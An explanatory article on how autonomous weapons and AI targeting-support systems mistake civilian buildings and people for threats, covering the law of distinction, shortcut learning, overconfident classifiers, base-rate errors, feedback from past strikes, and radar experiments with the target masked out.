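# How autonomous weapons and targeting software mistake civilian buildings and people for threats

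## What target misidentification is, and where machines enter it

Target misidentification means treating a civilian person or object as a military target in the belief that it is one. Soldiers have always made this mistake. But armed forces now use software to search images, intercepted messages and other data for targets, so the mistake can also start in the software or pass through it unnoticed.

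In a hypothetical case of target misidentification, a military trains a program on images of sites it has attacked, many of which had a perimeter wall, a radio mast and trucks in a yard. The program then scans new images of a town and flags a walled building with a mast and four parked trucks as a probable command post. The building is a school, the mast carries a mobile-phone antenna, and the trucks are delivering desks. Anyone who lived on the street would know this, and a soldier who had patrolled it for a month might too. The program has only the image, which does resemble the earlier targets. The wall, the mast and the trucks are similarity cues, which are features that a system has learned to link with past targets, whether or not they make something a target.

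Whether the flag leads to an attack depends on what the program is connected to.

### Weapons that select targets, and software that proposes them

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body most closely associated with the law of war, uses nearly the same definition in *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019). The ICRC points out that because the user activates the weapon against a general target profile, the user does not know which particular object it will hit, or exactly when and where. The definition does not require machine learning, and the autonomous weapons that the ICRC described in 2019 generally ran on simple, rule-based software. They included air-defence systems that shoot down incoming missiles, and loitering munitions (a cross between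 a missile and a drone) that home in on a radar's known radio signature.

A decision-support system finds, ranks or recommends targets for people who decide whether to attack. The best-known examples are two Israeli systems, Lavender and Gospel. According to *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026), Lavender gives people a risk score, and Gospel proposes physical targets such as buildings, bridges and tunnels. Outsiders know about Lavender mainly from journalists' interviews with Israeli intelligence staff, so they can't fully verify how it works.

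Automatic target recognition is software that detects objects in sensor data and assigns them to target classes. It can be part of an autonomous weapon or of a system that only advises a human operator. The ICRC cites a 2017 survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute that found 154 weapon systems with some autonomy in targeting. Of these, 49 met the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon, and another 50 used automatic target recognition only to advise a human operator. The figures are old and the survey did not claim to be complete, but it shows that a weapon system can use recognition software without being an autonomous weapon.

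Ukrainian firms sell drone modules for what the trade calls "last-mile" autonomy, in which a person flies the drone and picks the target, and software takes over if jamming cuts the radio link. Wood and colleagues point out that many such drones are not autonomous weapons in most of their uses, though they remain capable of operating as such. Knowing which product was used in a strike is therefore not enough to tell whether a person or the software selected the target.

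People disagree about how much the line matters. Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it* (June 2026) reports US commanders' position that AI may support the process that leads to a strike but must not control it. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, calls the separation "pretty superficial in practice" in Democracy Now!'s interview *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain* (August 2026). She cites automation bias, a person's tendency to accept a machine's advice even when the available evidence contradicts it. If an analyst under time pressure approves whatever the software proposes, the school is no safer than it would be under an autonomous weapon.

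That is a claim about how well people review, and experiments can test it. The distinction between decision-support systems and autonomous weapons still helps investigators trace an error. With a decision-support system, a particular person had the chance to learn that the building was a school, and investigators can ask why they did not. An autonomous weapon can strike the building without anyone having looked at it.

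### From sensor to strike

Armed forces call the sequence of steps in an attack the "kill chain". *What is the kill chain*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, lists six stages: find an object, fix its coordinates and confirm its status, track it, choose the means of attack, engage, and assess the result. *Mapping AI to The Naval Kill Chain*, a study from the US Naval Postgraduate School, considered how AI might improve each of them.

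The most complete public account of such a sequence is fictional. In July 2026 the AI Now Institute and Airwars, a group that investigates civilian harm from air strikes, published *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, an illustrated story in which an army watches a town across the border. The events are invented and simplified, so they can't be used to estimate how often errors occur. Airwars says the technology is real and that advanced militaries use it today, including in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran. The system in the story is a decision-support system throughout.

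Satellites, drones, phone networks and hacked street cameras first collect data. Detection software then searches it for objects or changes that stand out. In the story, the software flags twelve sites of unusual activity in a month, including a disused community centre where unmarked trucks come and go. In the hypothetical school's case, the software would detect the trucks at this stage but not yet interpret them.

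In classification, a model assigns each object to a category. The model is often a convolutional neural network (a program that learns visual patterns from labelled images). The software on the story's surveillance drone labels some objects as crates and, based on size and gait, labels four people as military-aged males. The school is labelled a "probable command post" at this step.

The next step is nomination, in which a system combines classifications with other evidence and proposes a person or place for attack. The army in the story scores each resident from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to belong to the enemy force, and treats anyone who scores seven or higher as a member. A 30-year-old man called Christo scores seven. His score is based partly on his social media posts, the share of his online contacts who are enemy soldiers (about 20% on one platform and 30% on another), six phone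 calls, and three journeys near an enemy base.

A person then reviews the nomination. The fictional analyst has three minutes, cannot read Christo's regional dialect, relies on machine translation, skips part of the evidence and confirms the score. An analyst reviewing the school might do better by checking a street map or a list of schools, or by phoning someone who has been there. An autonomous weapon detects, classifies and selects targets itself. After activation, either no person reviews its selection or a supervisor can only abort the attack.

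The Ukrainian ministry says the purpose of assessment after a strike is to decide whether to attack again, so the assessor checks whether the object was destroyed. Whether it was the right target is a separate question, and a strike that destroys a school by mistake can pass this check. If the military later trains its software on past strikes, as in the hypothetical case, the data may include the school as an example of a correctly identified target.

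### Four routes to the wrong building

The error in the opening example is a misread image, in which the sensor data are accurate but the model puts the object in the wrong class. According to the ICRC, such errors happen because image recognition software does not understand meaning or context, so it makes mistakes that a person never would. One mechanism behind them is shortcut learning, in which a model relies on an easy cue that separates the classes in its training data but fails elsewhere.

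A wrong inference from behaviour can occur even when every image is read correctly. For example, trucks may really be arriving at a building after dark, but that doesn't make the building a depot. Lavender also relies on behavioural evidence, which according to Wood and colleagues includes patterns of calls and messages, social media connections and frequent changes of residence. But people who flee fighting also change residence often, and a doctor or a grocer may be in regular touch with fighters. Faulty input can make such errors worse. Khlaaf recounts a case from an Associated Press investigation in which Israeli translation software rendered an Arabic word for a payment as "payload", which put people on a target list, though someone caught the error.

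A stale record is a database entry that was once correct but that nobody updated when the site changed. Suppose a school occupies a former barracks, and the military's list of sites still labels it "barracks". The software retrieves that entry correctly, and no model has compared the building with anything.

The remaining route to misidentification is an error in location, which can happen even when everyone is right about what the target is. For example, a militia may operate a transmitter in a neighbourhood, but the estimate of its position is off by two hundred metres, and the coordinates fall on a school.

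Only misread images and wrong inferences from behaviour can come from learned similarity cues, because only they involve a model that classifies a new case by its likeness to old ones. Better training data might reduce these errors, but it would not help with an outdated database entry or a bad coordinate. Those errors require someone to check the record and the position before the attack, which the Ukrainian ministry's scheme places in the "fix" stage.

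The routes can also combine. An analyst who doubts the software's flag might check the site list, find "barracks", and take an outdated record as independent confirmation of a misread image. The wreckage looks much the same whichever route led to it, so a ruined school is not evidence of a classifier's mistake without the targeting file. Commentators have suspected AI in the 2026 strike on a school at Minab, Iran, for example, but Hehir (2026) notes in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* that most of the blame has fallen on human error.

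### The legal rule, and why it turns on use

The rule of distinction in the law of war allows parties to a conflict to attack only combatants and military objectives. Its main treaty text is *Additional Protocol I of 1977* to the Geneva Conventions. Article 48 requires the parties to distinguish at all times between civilians and combatants, and between civilian objects and military objectives.

Under Article 52, an object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it would offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Every other object is civilian. The legal scholars Sassòli and Cameron observe that the treaty defines civilian objects only by exclusion, and that this underlines how few things may lawfully be attacked.

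When in doubt, Article 52(3) requires an attacker to presume that an object normally used for civilian purposes, such as a school, home or place of worship, is not being used to contribute effectively to military action. Article 50 likewise requires an attacker to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt.

The presumption therefore concerns what people are doing in the building, and appearance matters only as evidence of that. A tank is a military objective by its nature, so software that correctly recognises one has mostly answered the legal question. A school is not, but it can become a military objective if an army puts a headquarters in it, and stop being one when the headquarters leaves, with the same wall and mast standing throughout. Software that matches shapes can detect that the building looks like former command posts. That may be a reason to look further, but it doesn't establish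 whether anyone is using the building as a command post now.

The presumption protects objects "normally dedicated to civilian purposes", so in practice an attacker has to know, or find out, that a building is a school before doubting whether it is being used for military purposes. If the screen shows only "compound, probable command post", the reviewer may never have the doubt that the rule is meant to resolve.

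The law requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target, and what is feasible depends on circumstances. In *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), Human Rights Watch argues that a military that chooses a fast AI-enabled method cannot then use the resulting lack of time as an excuse for not checking.

Several states with large or active armed forces are outside the treaty. As of June 2025, 175 states had ratified it, according to Wikipedia's *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*. The United States, Iran and Pakistan signed but never ratified, and Israel, India and Turkey have not signed. Customary law, which arises from the general practice of states, still binds them whether or not they join a treaty. The International Court of Justice counted distinction among the "intransgressible" principles of that law in 1996, and the ICRC notes in its casebook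 that customary rules on the conduct of hostilities run parallel to the Protocol and extend to civil wars. The basic rule therefore applies to non-parties, but this does not by itself establish that each of them accepts the presumption about doubtful buildings as worded in Article 52(3).

### How far the public record reaches

None of the works named above documents a confirmed case in which an autonomous weapon struck a civilian building because the building had a feature the weapon had learned to associate with targets. Human Rights Watch and Airwars, which campaign on or investigate this subject, would have reason to publicise such a case, but their silence does not prove that it has never happened.

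Part of the explanation may be how armed forces have used these weapons. In 2019 the ICRC found that almost all of them were under human supervision, that they attacked objects such as missiles, vehicles and radars, and that they mostly operated at sea or around bases, away from dense civilian populations. A rule-based weapon that struck the wrong radar would also fall outside the definition, because it does not use machine learning. Since then, Human Rights Watch has listed several autonomous weapons that integrate AI, including Ukraine's Saker Scout and Russia's Lancet. It says the Turkish Kargu-2 drone was "reportedly" used in Libya.

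The closest documented case involves a decision-support system and a parked car. On the night of 2–3 February 2024, the United States struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. That month Schuyler Moore, chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that computer vision had helped identify the targets through Project Maven, a Pentagon programme. One of the strikes in Iraq killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, and the US military later accepted that it had killed a civilian. *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), a joint investigation by Airwars and the newspaper The Independent, linked his death to Moore's statement.

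It is unclear whether AI played a part in this strike. A Central Command spokesperson first told the investigators that there was "no indication" of AI at any point in the targeting, and then that the military had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was among those Moore had described. Even if AI did help to choose the target, the software may have identified it correctly and al-Rawi may have died because he was nearby. His family say he was standing a few metres from the car when the strike hit it. The public facts do not show a misidentification of any kind, let alone one that began with a similarity cue.

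The spokesperson's answer matters more for the general question than for this one death. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of US assessments of civilian harm and reports that they have so far not covered the technology used to choose targets. If software flagged a school because of its mast and trucks, and a strike followed, such an assessment could record the deaths accurately without mentioning the software.

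## How a classifier learns to treat resemblance as threat

Many classifiers, the programs that sort objects into categories, learn from examples. Such a classifier can link radio masts to command posts without anyone writing that rule, because it calculates the link from past labels. The calculation works the same way in a decision-support system and in an autonomous weapon.

### From labelled examples to a score

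Training starts with examples that people have labelled, say a few thousand images of buildings, each marked "threat" or "civilian". The program turns each image into features, which are numbers that describe what is in it. In a simple model, a feature might be 1 if the building has a perimeter wall and 0 if it doesn't. A neural network works out its own features from the pixels, and they may not match anything that has a name. In both cases the model then multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results to a starting value to get a score. A logistic function turns the score into a probability between 0 and 1:

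probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

A hypothetical model starts with a score of −3 and adds 1.5 for a perimeter wall, 2 for a neighbouring military base and 1 for a mast.

| Building | Sum | Score | Threat probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| House with none of the cues | −3 | −3 | 0.05 |
| Walled building with a mast | −3 + 1.5 + 1 | −0.5 | 0.38 |
| School with a wall, a mast and a base next door | −3 + 1.5 + 2 + 1 | 1.5 | 0.82 |
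| The same school, if the model had a playground cue weighted −3 | 1.5 − 3 | −1.5 | 0.18 |

The playground would settle the matter, but this model never learned a weight for it because its training set held no such schools. The way training sets the weights shows why. The model scores an example, compares the probability with the label (1 for a threat, 0 for civilian) and adjusts every weight:

change in weight = step size × (label − probability) × feature

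If the training set includes the school, correctly labelled civilian, the label minus the probability is −0.82, so training lowers the weight of every feature the school has, including the playground. Real command posts in the set raise the weights for the wall, the base and the mast again, but they don't have playgrounds, so after many such examples the playground's weight ends well below zero. If no building in the set has a playground, that feature is always 0 and its weight stays at its starting value of zero. The school then scores 0.82 even if the playground is clearly visible in the image.

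The formula does not include the reasons a building is a command post. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) explain in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* that this kind of training picks any feature that reliably separates the classes in a given dataset, and that the most common training objective encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor. If every command post in the dataset stands beside a base and no civilian building does, the network can classify them all correctly from the base alone, and training may do little to develop weights for guards, antennas or vehicles.

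Israel's target-finding software, a decision-support system, had this kind of gap in its training data. *Gaza Conflict 2021 Assessment* (2021), by the Jewish Institute for National Security of America (JINSA), says the military lacked data to train its algorithms on what is not a target, because nobody had kept records of the candidates that analysts examined and rejected. JINSA promotes US-Israeli military cooperation and praises the software in the same passage, so it had no obvious motive to invent the flaw. In Brumfiel's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023), Blaise Misztal, JINSA's vice president for policy, said he hoped the military had since fixed it.

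Rejected candidates are especially useful for training because they looked suspicious enough for someone to examine but turned out to be something else, as a walled school with a mast might. Developers can fill the civilian class with ordinary houses instead, but few of those have walls and masts, so they would do little to reduce the weight the classifier gives those features.

### Shortcuts and changed surroundings

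Researchers had many names for this reliance on easy cues that fail elsewhere before Geirhos and colleagues called it "shortcut learning". One of their examples is a network that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays well at the hospitals in its training data but surprisingly badly at new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, partly from a metal token visible on the scan, and predicted pneumonia partly from how common the disease was there.

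In a small demonstration, researchers trained a network to tell stars from moons, but always put the stars in the top right or bottom left of the image and the moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new images laid out the same way. When the shapes appeared in other positions, its accuracy fell to chance, because it had learned to use position instead of shape. Both rules fitted the training images equally well, so nothing in those images indicated which one the researchers wanted.

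Ordinary testing won't reveal this. Developers usually set aside a random part of their data for testing, so the test images share whatever coincidences the training images have. The invented model could score very well on such a test, since the test set would have no walled schools either. Collecting more data of the same kind may not help, because shortcut opportunities persist even in very large datasets, as Geirhos and colleagues note.

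A shortcut causes errors when there is a distribution shift, meaning that the data a model processes in use differs from its training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes shifts that leave the correct label unchanged, such as noise in an image, from shifts that introduce a class absent from the training data.

The Pentagon's Project Maven used software to label objects in drone video for analysts, who corrected its mistakes. Government Executive's *The Pentagon’s New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* (2017) reports that the team trained the algorithms on thousands of hours of archived drone video from the Middle East, then first deployed them in a place that looked different. Jack Shanahan, the general in charge, told Government Executive that there might be more scrub, fewer buildings or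 animals that had not appeared in the training videos. He said the software still worked, and the team refined it six times in about eight days.

*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes soldiers who noticed that an algorithm in the later Maven Smart System, also a decision-support system, was doing worse as the weather changed. They worked with its developers to improve it. Armed forces can therefore fix some such problems quickly, but only once someone notices them. A false label on a building that nobody on the team has visited can be harder to notice than a missed truck in plain view, because it may look just like a correct label.

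Shortcut errors can happen without anyone trying to deceive the software. A school that has always had a mast can cause one. *The Weapon that Mistook a School Bus for an Ostrich* (Amoroso, Garcia and Tamburrini, 2022) deals mainly with a different problem, inputs that someone has altered on purpose to fool a model, and its title refers to one such experiment. The two problems may share a cause, since Geirhos and colleagues suggest that deliberate attacks work partly by changing patterns the model relies on.

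### Why a model can be confident about something unfamiliar

Many classifiers compute a score for each class and convert the scores into shares that add up to 1. They use a function called softmax, which raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. Suppose a model has classes for command posts, depots and barracks but none for schools, and a school scores 4, 1 and 0 on them. Softmax gives "command post" a share of 0.94. Because the shares must add up to 1 across the three military classes, this means only that the school is much more like a command post than like the other two, though it can be mistaken for near-certainty that the building is a command post.

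Li and colleagues describe a classifier that is trained only to separate cats from dogs and then shown an aeroplane. If the aeroplane happens to have a feature that separates cats from dogs, the model may confidently label it a cat or a dog. A person could easily see that it is neither, but the model's training included no signal for telling either animal from an aeroplane.

One possible safeguard is abstention, in which the system gives no label when its confidence is too low. A decision-support system could pass such cases to an analyst without a recommendation, and an autonomous weapon could hold its fire. But a rule that abstains whenever the probability lies between 0.3 and 0.7 would not stop either invented model from labeling the school, because both give it a probability outside that range.

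Developers have therefore tried to detect unfamiliar inputs separately. As *Frustratingly Easy Feature Reconstruction for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) explains, the usual method scores how likely each input is to come from the same source as the training data and rejects inputs that score below a threshold. Some methods compute this score from the classifier's confidence. Others measure how far the input's features lie from those of the training examples.

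Li and colleagues tested both approaches, mainly on photographs, and found serious limits. When they set the threshold so that confidence-based detectors accepted 95% of familiar images, the detectors also accepted an average of over 60% of unfamiliar ones across 14 models. A stricter threshold would reject more unfamiliar images, but it would also reject valid ones, including real targets in a targeting system, because models are often unsure about familiar images that contain several objects.

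Measuring distance between features did not solve the problem. In one test, the network had been trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, and the detector had to rank images of dogs as less familiar than images of those classes. Given one random image of each kind, it ranked them correctly about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Training had not required the network to learn features that separate cats from dogs, so its internal descriptions of the two largely overlapped. A school and a command post may overlap in the same way if the only features a model has learned are walls, masts and neighbouring bases.

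Adding a class for "anything else" may help only with things that resemble the examples in it. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of other things. The extra class caught bottles and cans, which are like cups, but did poorly on hamsters and mice. This suggests that a targeting model with a "civilian" class of houses and shops may not recognize schools as civilian unless its training examples include them. Li and colleagues acknowledge that larger models trained on more varied images generally do better, but even the largest one they tested had over 5% error on a difficult set of images, assuming the best possible detector for its features. They used everyday photographs rather than aerial views of towns, so their percentages don't carry over to military systems, but their explanation should apply to any model that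 has learned only to separate the classes it was given.

Other research concerns inputs that are far from anything in the training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that, for a common family of neural networks, multiplying almost any input by a large enough number pushes confidence in some class arbitrarily close to 1. Abstaining at low confidence cannot catch those cases. The proof does not apply directly to images, because pixel values have a maximum. The team also found a training method that lowered confidence on random noise and unrelated pictures. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) offers a mathematical guarantee against the same problem by adding an extra class. But a guarantee about distant inputs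 gives the school little protection, because the school lies too close to the training examples.

A detector of unfamiliar inputs may also miss the model's mistakes on familiar ones. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) cites several recent studies in which methods tuned to spot unfamiliar inputs generally did poorly at spotting wrong answers. A model might misclassify a walled school because its training data included no buildings of that kind, or even though the data did include them, and a military would need protection against both errors.

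### When most buildings are civilian

Even a model with a low error rate can produce mostly wrong flags if the base rate, the share of examined objects that are military targets, is low. Suppose a system examines 10,000 buildings, of which 100 are military, and flags 90% of the military buildings and 5% of the civilian ones. It would flag 90 military buildings and 495 civilian ones, which are called false positives.

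The system correctly flags 90 military buildings, but it also flags 5% of the 9,900 civilian ones, which is 495. About 15% of its 585 flags are therefore right. If the developers had tested the same system on equal numbers of military and civilian buildings, about 95% of its flags would have been right. For even half of the flags to be right in the town, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.9%.

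Now suppose the military moves the system to a district where many civilian buildings have walls and masts. The false-positive rate rises to 15%, which gives 1,485 false flags and the same 90 correct ones, so under 6% of the flags are correct. The weights haven't changed and the system still finds as many real targets as before, so a commander who looked only at the targets found would see no decline.

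The school's threat probability of 0.82 has the same weakness. If half of the buildings in the training set were threats but only one in a hundred buildings in the town is a threat, the school's score is too high by about 4.6 (the natural logarithm of 99). Correcting it would lower the score from 1.5 to −3.1 and the probability from 0.82 to about 0.04, assuming the cues are as common within each class in the town as they were in training. Developers can make this correction only if they have a fair estimate of the base rate, which a military looking for hidden sites may not have.

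These figures are invented, but according to Lawfare, more than half of Project Maven's detections were wrong during its early deployment. The detections covered people, vehicles and other objects, and the figure doesn't show whether rare targets or poor recognition caused most of the errors.

A system whose flags are mostly wrong can still be useful for searching. In the first example, it cuts 10,000 buildings to 585 and keeps 90 of the 100 real targets. A second check with the same error rates but entirely separate evidence would leave 81 correct flags and about 25 false ones, so roughly three-quarters would be right. If the second check relies on the same wall and mast, though, it will tend to make the same mistakes. In a decision-support system, the analyst is supposed to be that second check. An autonomous weapon would have no such check unless its designers built one in.

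### When past strikes become training labels

Armed forces already train recognition software on records of earlier fighting. In March 2026 Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, announced that Ukrainian and allied companies could use millions of drone videos to train automated targeting (DroneXL, 2026). The Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media says the videos show attacks on soldiers and vehicles, and that people have annotated millions of their frames. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's new AI platform trains weapons on five million frames* describes the collection as a curated dataset of Russian military targets. The US company Enabled Intelligence has also added drone footage from Ukraine to the datasets it offers government and business customers, according to DefenseScoop (2026).

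Companies can also collect their own training examples. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says Ukrainian developers train small models on small datasets, some gathered during the companies' battlefield operations, and can retrain the models quickly. These models may steer a drone to a target that a person has chosen, or select targets without a person choosing them.

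JINSA describes a "virtuous cycle" in Israel's use of algorithms, which found patterns in existing data and so became better at finding similar patterns, and more targets, in new data. An Israeli colonel said that one system for finding people starts from a list of those previously incriminated, according to Israel Defense's *IDF used artificial intelligence to expose Hamas commanders, says top IDF commander*. The Jerusalem Post reports from the same talk that intelligence officers' feedback is used to improve the algorithm.

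The use of old targets to find new ones is well documented. None of these accounts describes a building that was struck by mistake and later became a training example of a correct target, so that possibility is conjecture. Probasco says the Maven Smart System can store assessments of the damage after a strike, but does not say that anyone trains a model on them. The Ukrainian material, as described, shows mostly soldiers and vehicles, which are easier to verify on video than what a building is used for.

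The conjecture is worth taking seriously because the mechanism is simple. In the invented example with 585 flags, if analysts accept all 90 correct ones and reject four-fifths of the false ones, 99 of the 189 accepted targets are civilian buildings. If the military then adds all 189 to the training set as threats, more than half of the new labels are wrong, and the next round of training raises the weights on whatever those civilian buildings have in common. If the developers also keep the 396 rejected buildings and label them civilian, much of the new data will push those weights back down. Corrections by analysts, of the kind Maven's team used, can therefore break the loop, provided that the analysts catch the errors and someone records them.

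A weaker form of feedback can occur without a mistaken strike. If analysts look mostly at places the software flags, the new examples will come from places that resemble the old targets, and the training set will still have few schools from anywhere else. Geirhos and colleagues mention a comparable effect in fairness research, where repeated feedback can increase a model's reliance on the majority group in its data.

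### Useful and misleading cues

All recognition depends on resemblance, so relying on it is not a defect in itself. A soldier also identifies a rocket launcher by its likeness to launchers seen before. People use context too. Geirhos and colleagues note that people react faster to an object in its expected surroundings, but that losing those surroundings harms their judgements much less than a network's.

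Animals take shortcuts too. Geirhos and colleagues describe an experiment in which rats seemed to navigate a maze by telling apart subtle colours, which was surprising because rats have poor colour vision. The rats were smelling the paint, and they could no longer do it once the experimenters controlled for smell. Researchers can test a classifier the same way, by changing one cue, keeping the rest of the scene the same, and checking whether the answer changes when it shouldn't. They have done this with radar images by removing the target and leaving the background.

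A cue's usefulness depends on what it is and where the system encounters it. A launch rail is part of what makes a vehicle a rocket launcher, so it remains good evidence in a new town. A neighbouring base is only part of a building's surroundings. Military buildings may often be next to a base, but the homes and schools of soldiers' families can be too, and the cue stays the same when a barracks becomes a school.

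The mast lies between them. In the invented model, its weight of 1 multiplies the odds of a threat by e (about 2.7). That weight is correct if, among buildings otherwise alike, masts are 2.7 times as common on command posts as on civilian buildings, which may be true in open country with no phone network. In a town where phone companies put antennas on schools and shops, masts may be equally common on both. If so, the correct weight there is zero, but the model will keep using a weight of 1 until someone retrains it with buildings from that town.

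## Experiments on radar target recognition with the target removed

Researchers have used radar images of parked vehicles to test directly whether automatic target recognition software depends on a target's surroundings. They hide the vehicle in each image, leave the ground around it visible, and check whether a neural network can still identify the vehicle, which it often can. The researchers ran the software on stored images and did not connect it to an autonomous weapon or a decision-support system.

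### Radar images and the two datasets

Synthetic aperture radar sends microwave pulses towards the ground from an aircraft, drone or satellite and records the echoes. A computer combines the echoes from many points along the flight path as if one very long antenna had received them. This gives a much sharper image than the real antenna could. A vehicle shows up as a cluster of bright points with a dark shadow behind it, where it blocked the pulses. The ground and plants around it appear as a speckled pattern.

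This kind of radar works at night, from long distances and in a wide range of weather, but its images are hard to read. Belloni, Aouf and colleagues note in *Explainability of Deep SAR ATR Through Feature Analysis* that an untrained person can't tell one target from another in them, and that automatic recognition can reduce the workload of the specialists who can. A vehicle also looks different depending on how steeply the radar points down at it (the depression angle).

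More than half of the studies in this field still use MSTAR, a US military dataset from the 1990s. It covers ten vehicles: two tanks, four armoured personnel carriers, a rocket launcher, an air-defence vehicle, a truck and a bulldozer. In the standard test, researchers train a network on images taken at a depression angle of 17° and test it on images taken at 15°. Modern networks classify about 99% of the test images correctly.

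Peng, Xie and colleagues (2023) point out in *Learning Invariant Representation via Contrastive Feature Alignment* that the MSTAR images of each vehicle often share one background, so a network can use the ground to identify the vehicle.

In *ATRNet-STAR*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) built a larger dataset to replace MSTAR, partly because of this "pseudo-correlation between target and background". They flew a radar on a drone over 40 types of civilian vehicle, from small cars to trucks, at four depression angles from 15° to 60°. The vehicles stood in five settings: a city, a factory, woodland, sandstone and bare soil.

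### Hiding the vehicle

*How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) ran the test on both datasets with ConvNeXt-Small, a modern image network. Shaya set every pixel in a square over the vehicle to zero, then trained and tested the network on images masked this way. In a second version, Shaya kept the square and blanked out everything else. The square was the same size for every vehicle in a given test, so it could not reveal the vehicle's size. Each figure is the average of three training runs.

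| Test | Whole image | Vehicle hidden | Background hidden | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSTAR, standard test | 99.1% | 73.3% | 98.5% | 10% |
| ATRNet-STAR, same scenes | 90.8% | 63.3% | 87.3% | 2.5% |
| ATRNet-STAR, new scenes | 22.8% | 6.9% | 30.8% | 2.5% |

On MSTAR, a 96-pixel-wide square hid the vehicle in each 128-pixel-wide image, leaving the network only a 16-pixel border of ground. The network still identified the vehicle correctly almost three times in four. A smaller square, which left more ground visible, gave nearly the same accuracy (74.9%), so the useful information was not confined to the area right beside the vehicle.

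The vehicles in ATRNet-STAR are not centred, so the position of the square might itself have been a clue. To check, Shaya trained a network on the square's position alone. It scored 5.2%, about twice chance but far below 63.3%.

A square also doesn't follow the outline of a shadow, and the end of a long shadow may have remained visible in some images. An older experiment avoids this problem. According to Peng and colleagues, Zhou and colleagues trained a network on MSTAR backgrounds with both the vehicle and its shadow removed, and the network still scored over 40%.

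ATRNet-STAR has the same problem, even though it uses five settings to avoid it. For the test with familiar scenes, Liu and colleagues split the images randomly between training and testing, so both sets can include the same vehicle on the same patch of ground, seen from slightly different directions.

Shaya's figures measure how much a network can learn from the background alone, not directly how much an ordinary network uses it when the vehicle is visible. Belloni and colleagues came closer to measuring that by training a network on whole MSTAR images and blacking out parts only during testing. According to Shaya's account, accuracy fell from 98% to 33% without the background and to 27% without the vehicle. The network therefore depended on the background almost as much as on the vehicle, although it may have made some of the errors because it had never processed images with black patches.

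### The same vehicles in new scenes

The last row of the table comes from a harder test that Liu and colleagues designed. The network is trained on vehicles on sandstone and bare soil, then tested on the same types of vehicle in the city, the factory and the woodland. In Shaya's version, accuracy on whole images was 96.8% for held-out images from the training scenes and 22.8% for images from the new ones.

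Hiding the background raised accuracy in the new scenes from 22.8% to 30.8%, with gains in all three, so the background had been causing errors there. A network trained on the background alone scored 75.6% in the familiar scenes but 6.9% in the new ones, barely above the 5.2% that another network got from the position of the square. Almost none of what the background network had learned about the ground applied to the new scenes.

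The background accounts for only part of the drop in accuracy. Even with the background hidden, accuracy fell by 64 points between the familiar scenes and the new ones, compared with 74 points for whole images. Liu and colleagues describe other causes. Buildings and roadside trees can hide part of a vehicle or put it in shadow, and echoes from nearby trees can overlap with the vehicle's own. The comparison may also understate the effect of the background, because about two-thirds of a typical square was still ground. The square was 80 pixels wide, while the median box around a vehicle was 45.

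### A network pretrained on radar images

ConvNeXt-Small had first been trained on ordinary photographs, so a network trained on more radar images might do better. Shaya repeated the tests with SARATR-X, whose developers had first trained it to fill in masked parts of about 180,000 radar images.

With the vehicle hidden, SARATR-X scored 79.2% on MSTAR and 67.5% on ATRNet-STAR, 4 to 6 points more than ConvNeXt-Small. The two networks scored almost the same on whole images, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the difference. Shaya concludes that SARATR-X relies more on the background. One possible reason is that a network learns a lot about terrain texture by filling in missing patches of radar images, but Shaya has not tested this.

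In new scenes, SARATR-X scored 16.8% on whole images and 26.1% with the background hidden. It ranked below ConvNeXt, but Liu and colleagues found the opposite order, with 19.5% for SARATR-X and 16.5% for a ConvNeXt network. Both did badly in both studies, and their ranking seems to depend on how researchers train them.

### When some vehicles have no reference images

A military that wants to recognise vehicles by radar needs reference images of each type from many angles, and its collection will have gaps. Shaya first measured how much a gap in angles lowers accuracy when the number of training images stays the same. Average accuracy was about 57% when the nearest training angle was 15° from the test angle, 39% at 30° and 26% at 45°.

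Spreading the same number of images over more angles did not help. A network trained only at 30° scored 71.0% on images taken at 45°. When half of its training images came from 15° instead, it scored 63.9%, because it had fewer images from the most useful angle.

Shaya then studied training data with gaps for only some vehicle types. In the most extreme version, the network trained on all 40 types at 15° but only 30 of them at 60°. Shaya tested it at 60° on the other ten, then repeated the experiment with different groups of ten until every type had been left out at 60° once. Each type had the same total number of training images.

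| Angle gap | Accuracy when no type has images at the test angle | Accuracy on missing types when the other 30 have them | Share of missing types' images given to one of those 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 71.0% | 68.6% | 26.4% |
| 30° | 41.0% | 28.7% | 68.7% |
| 45° | 22.4% | 9.0% | 89.5% |

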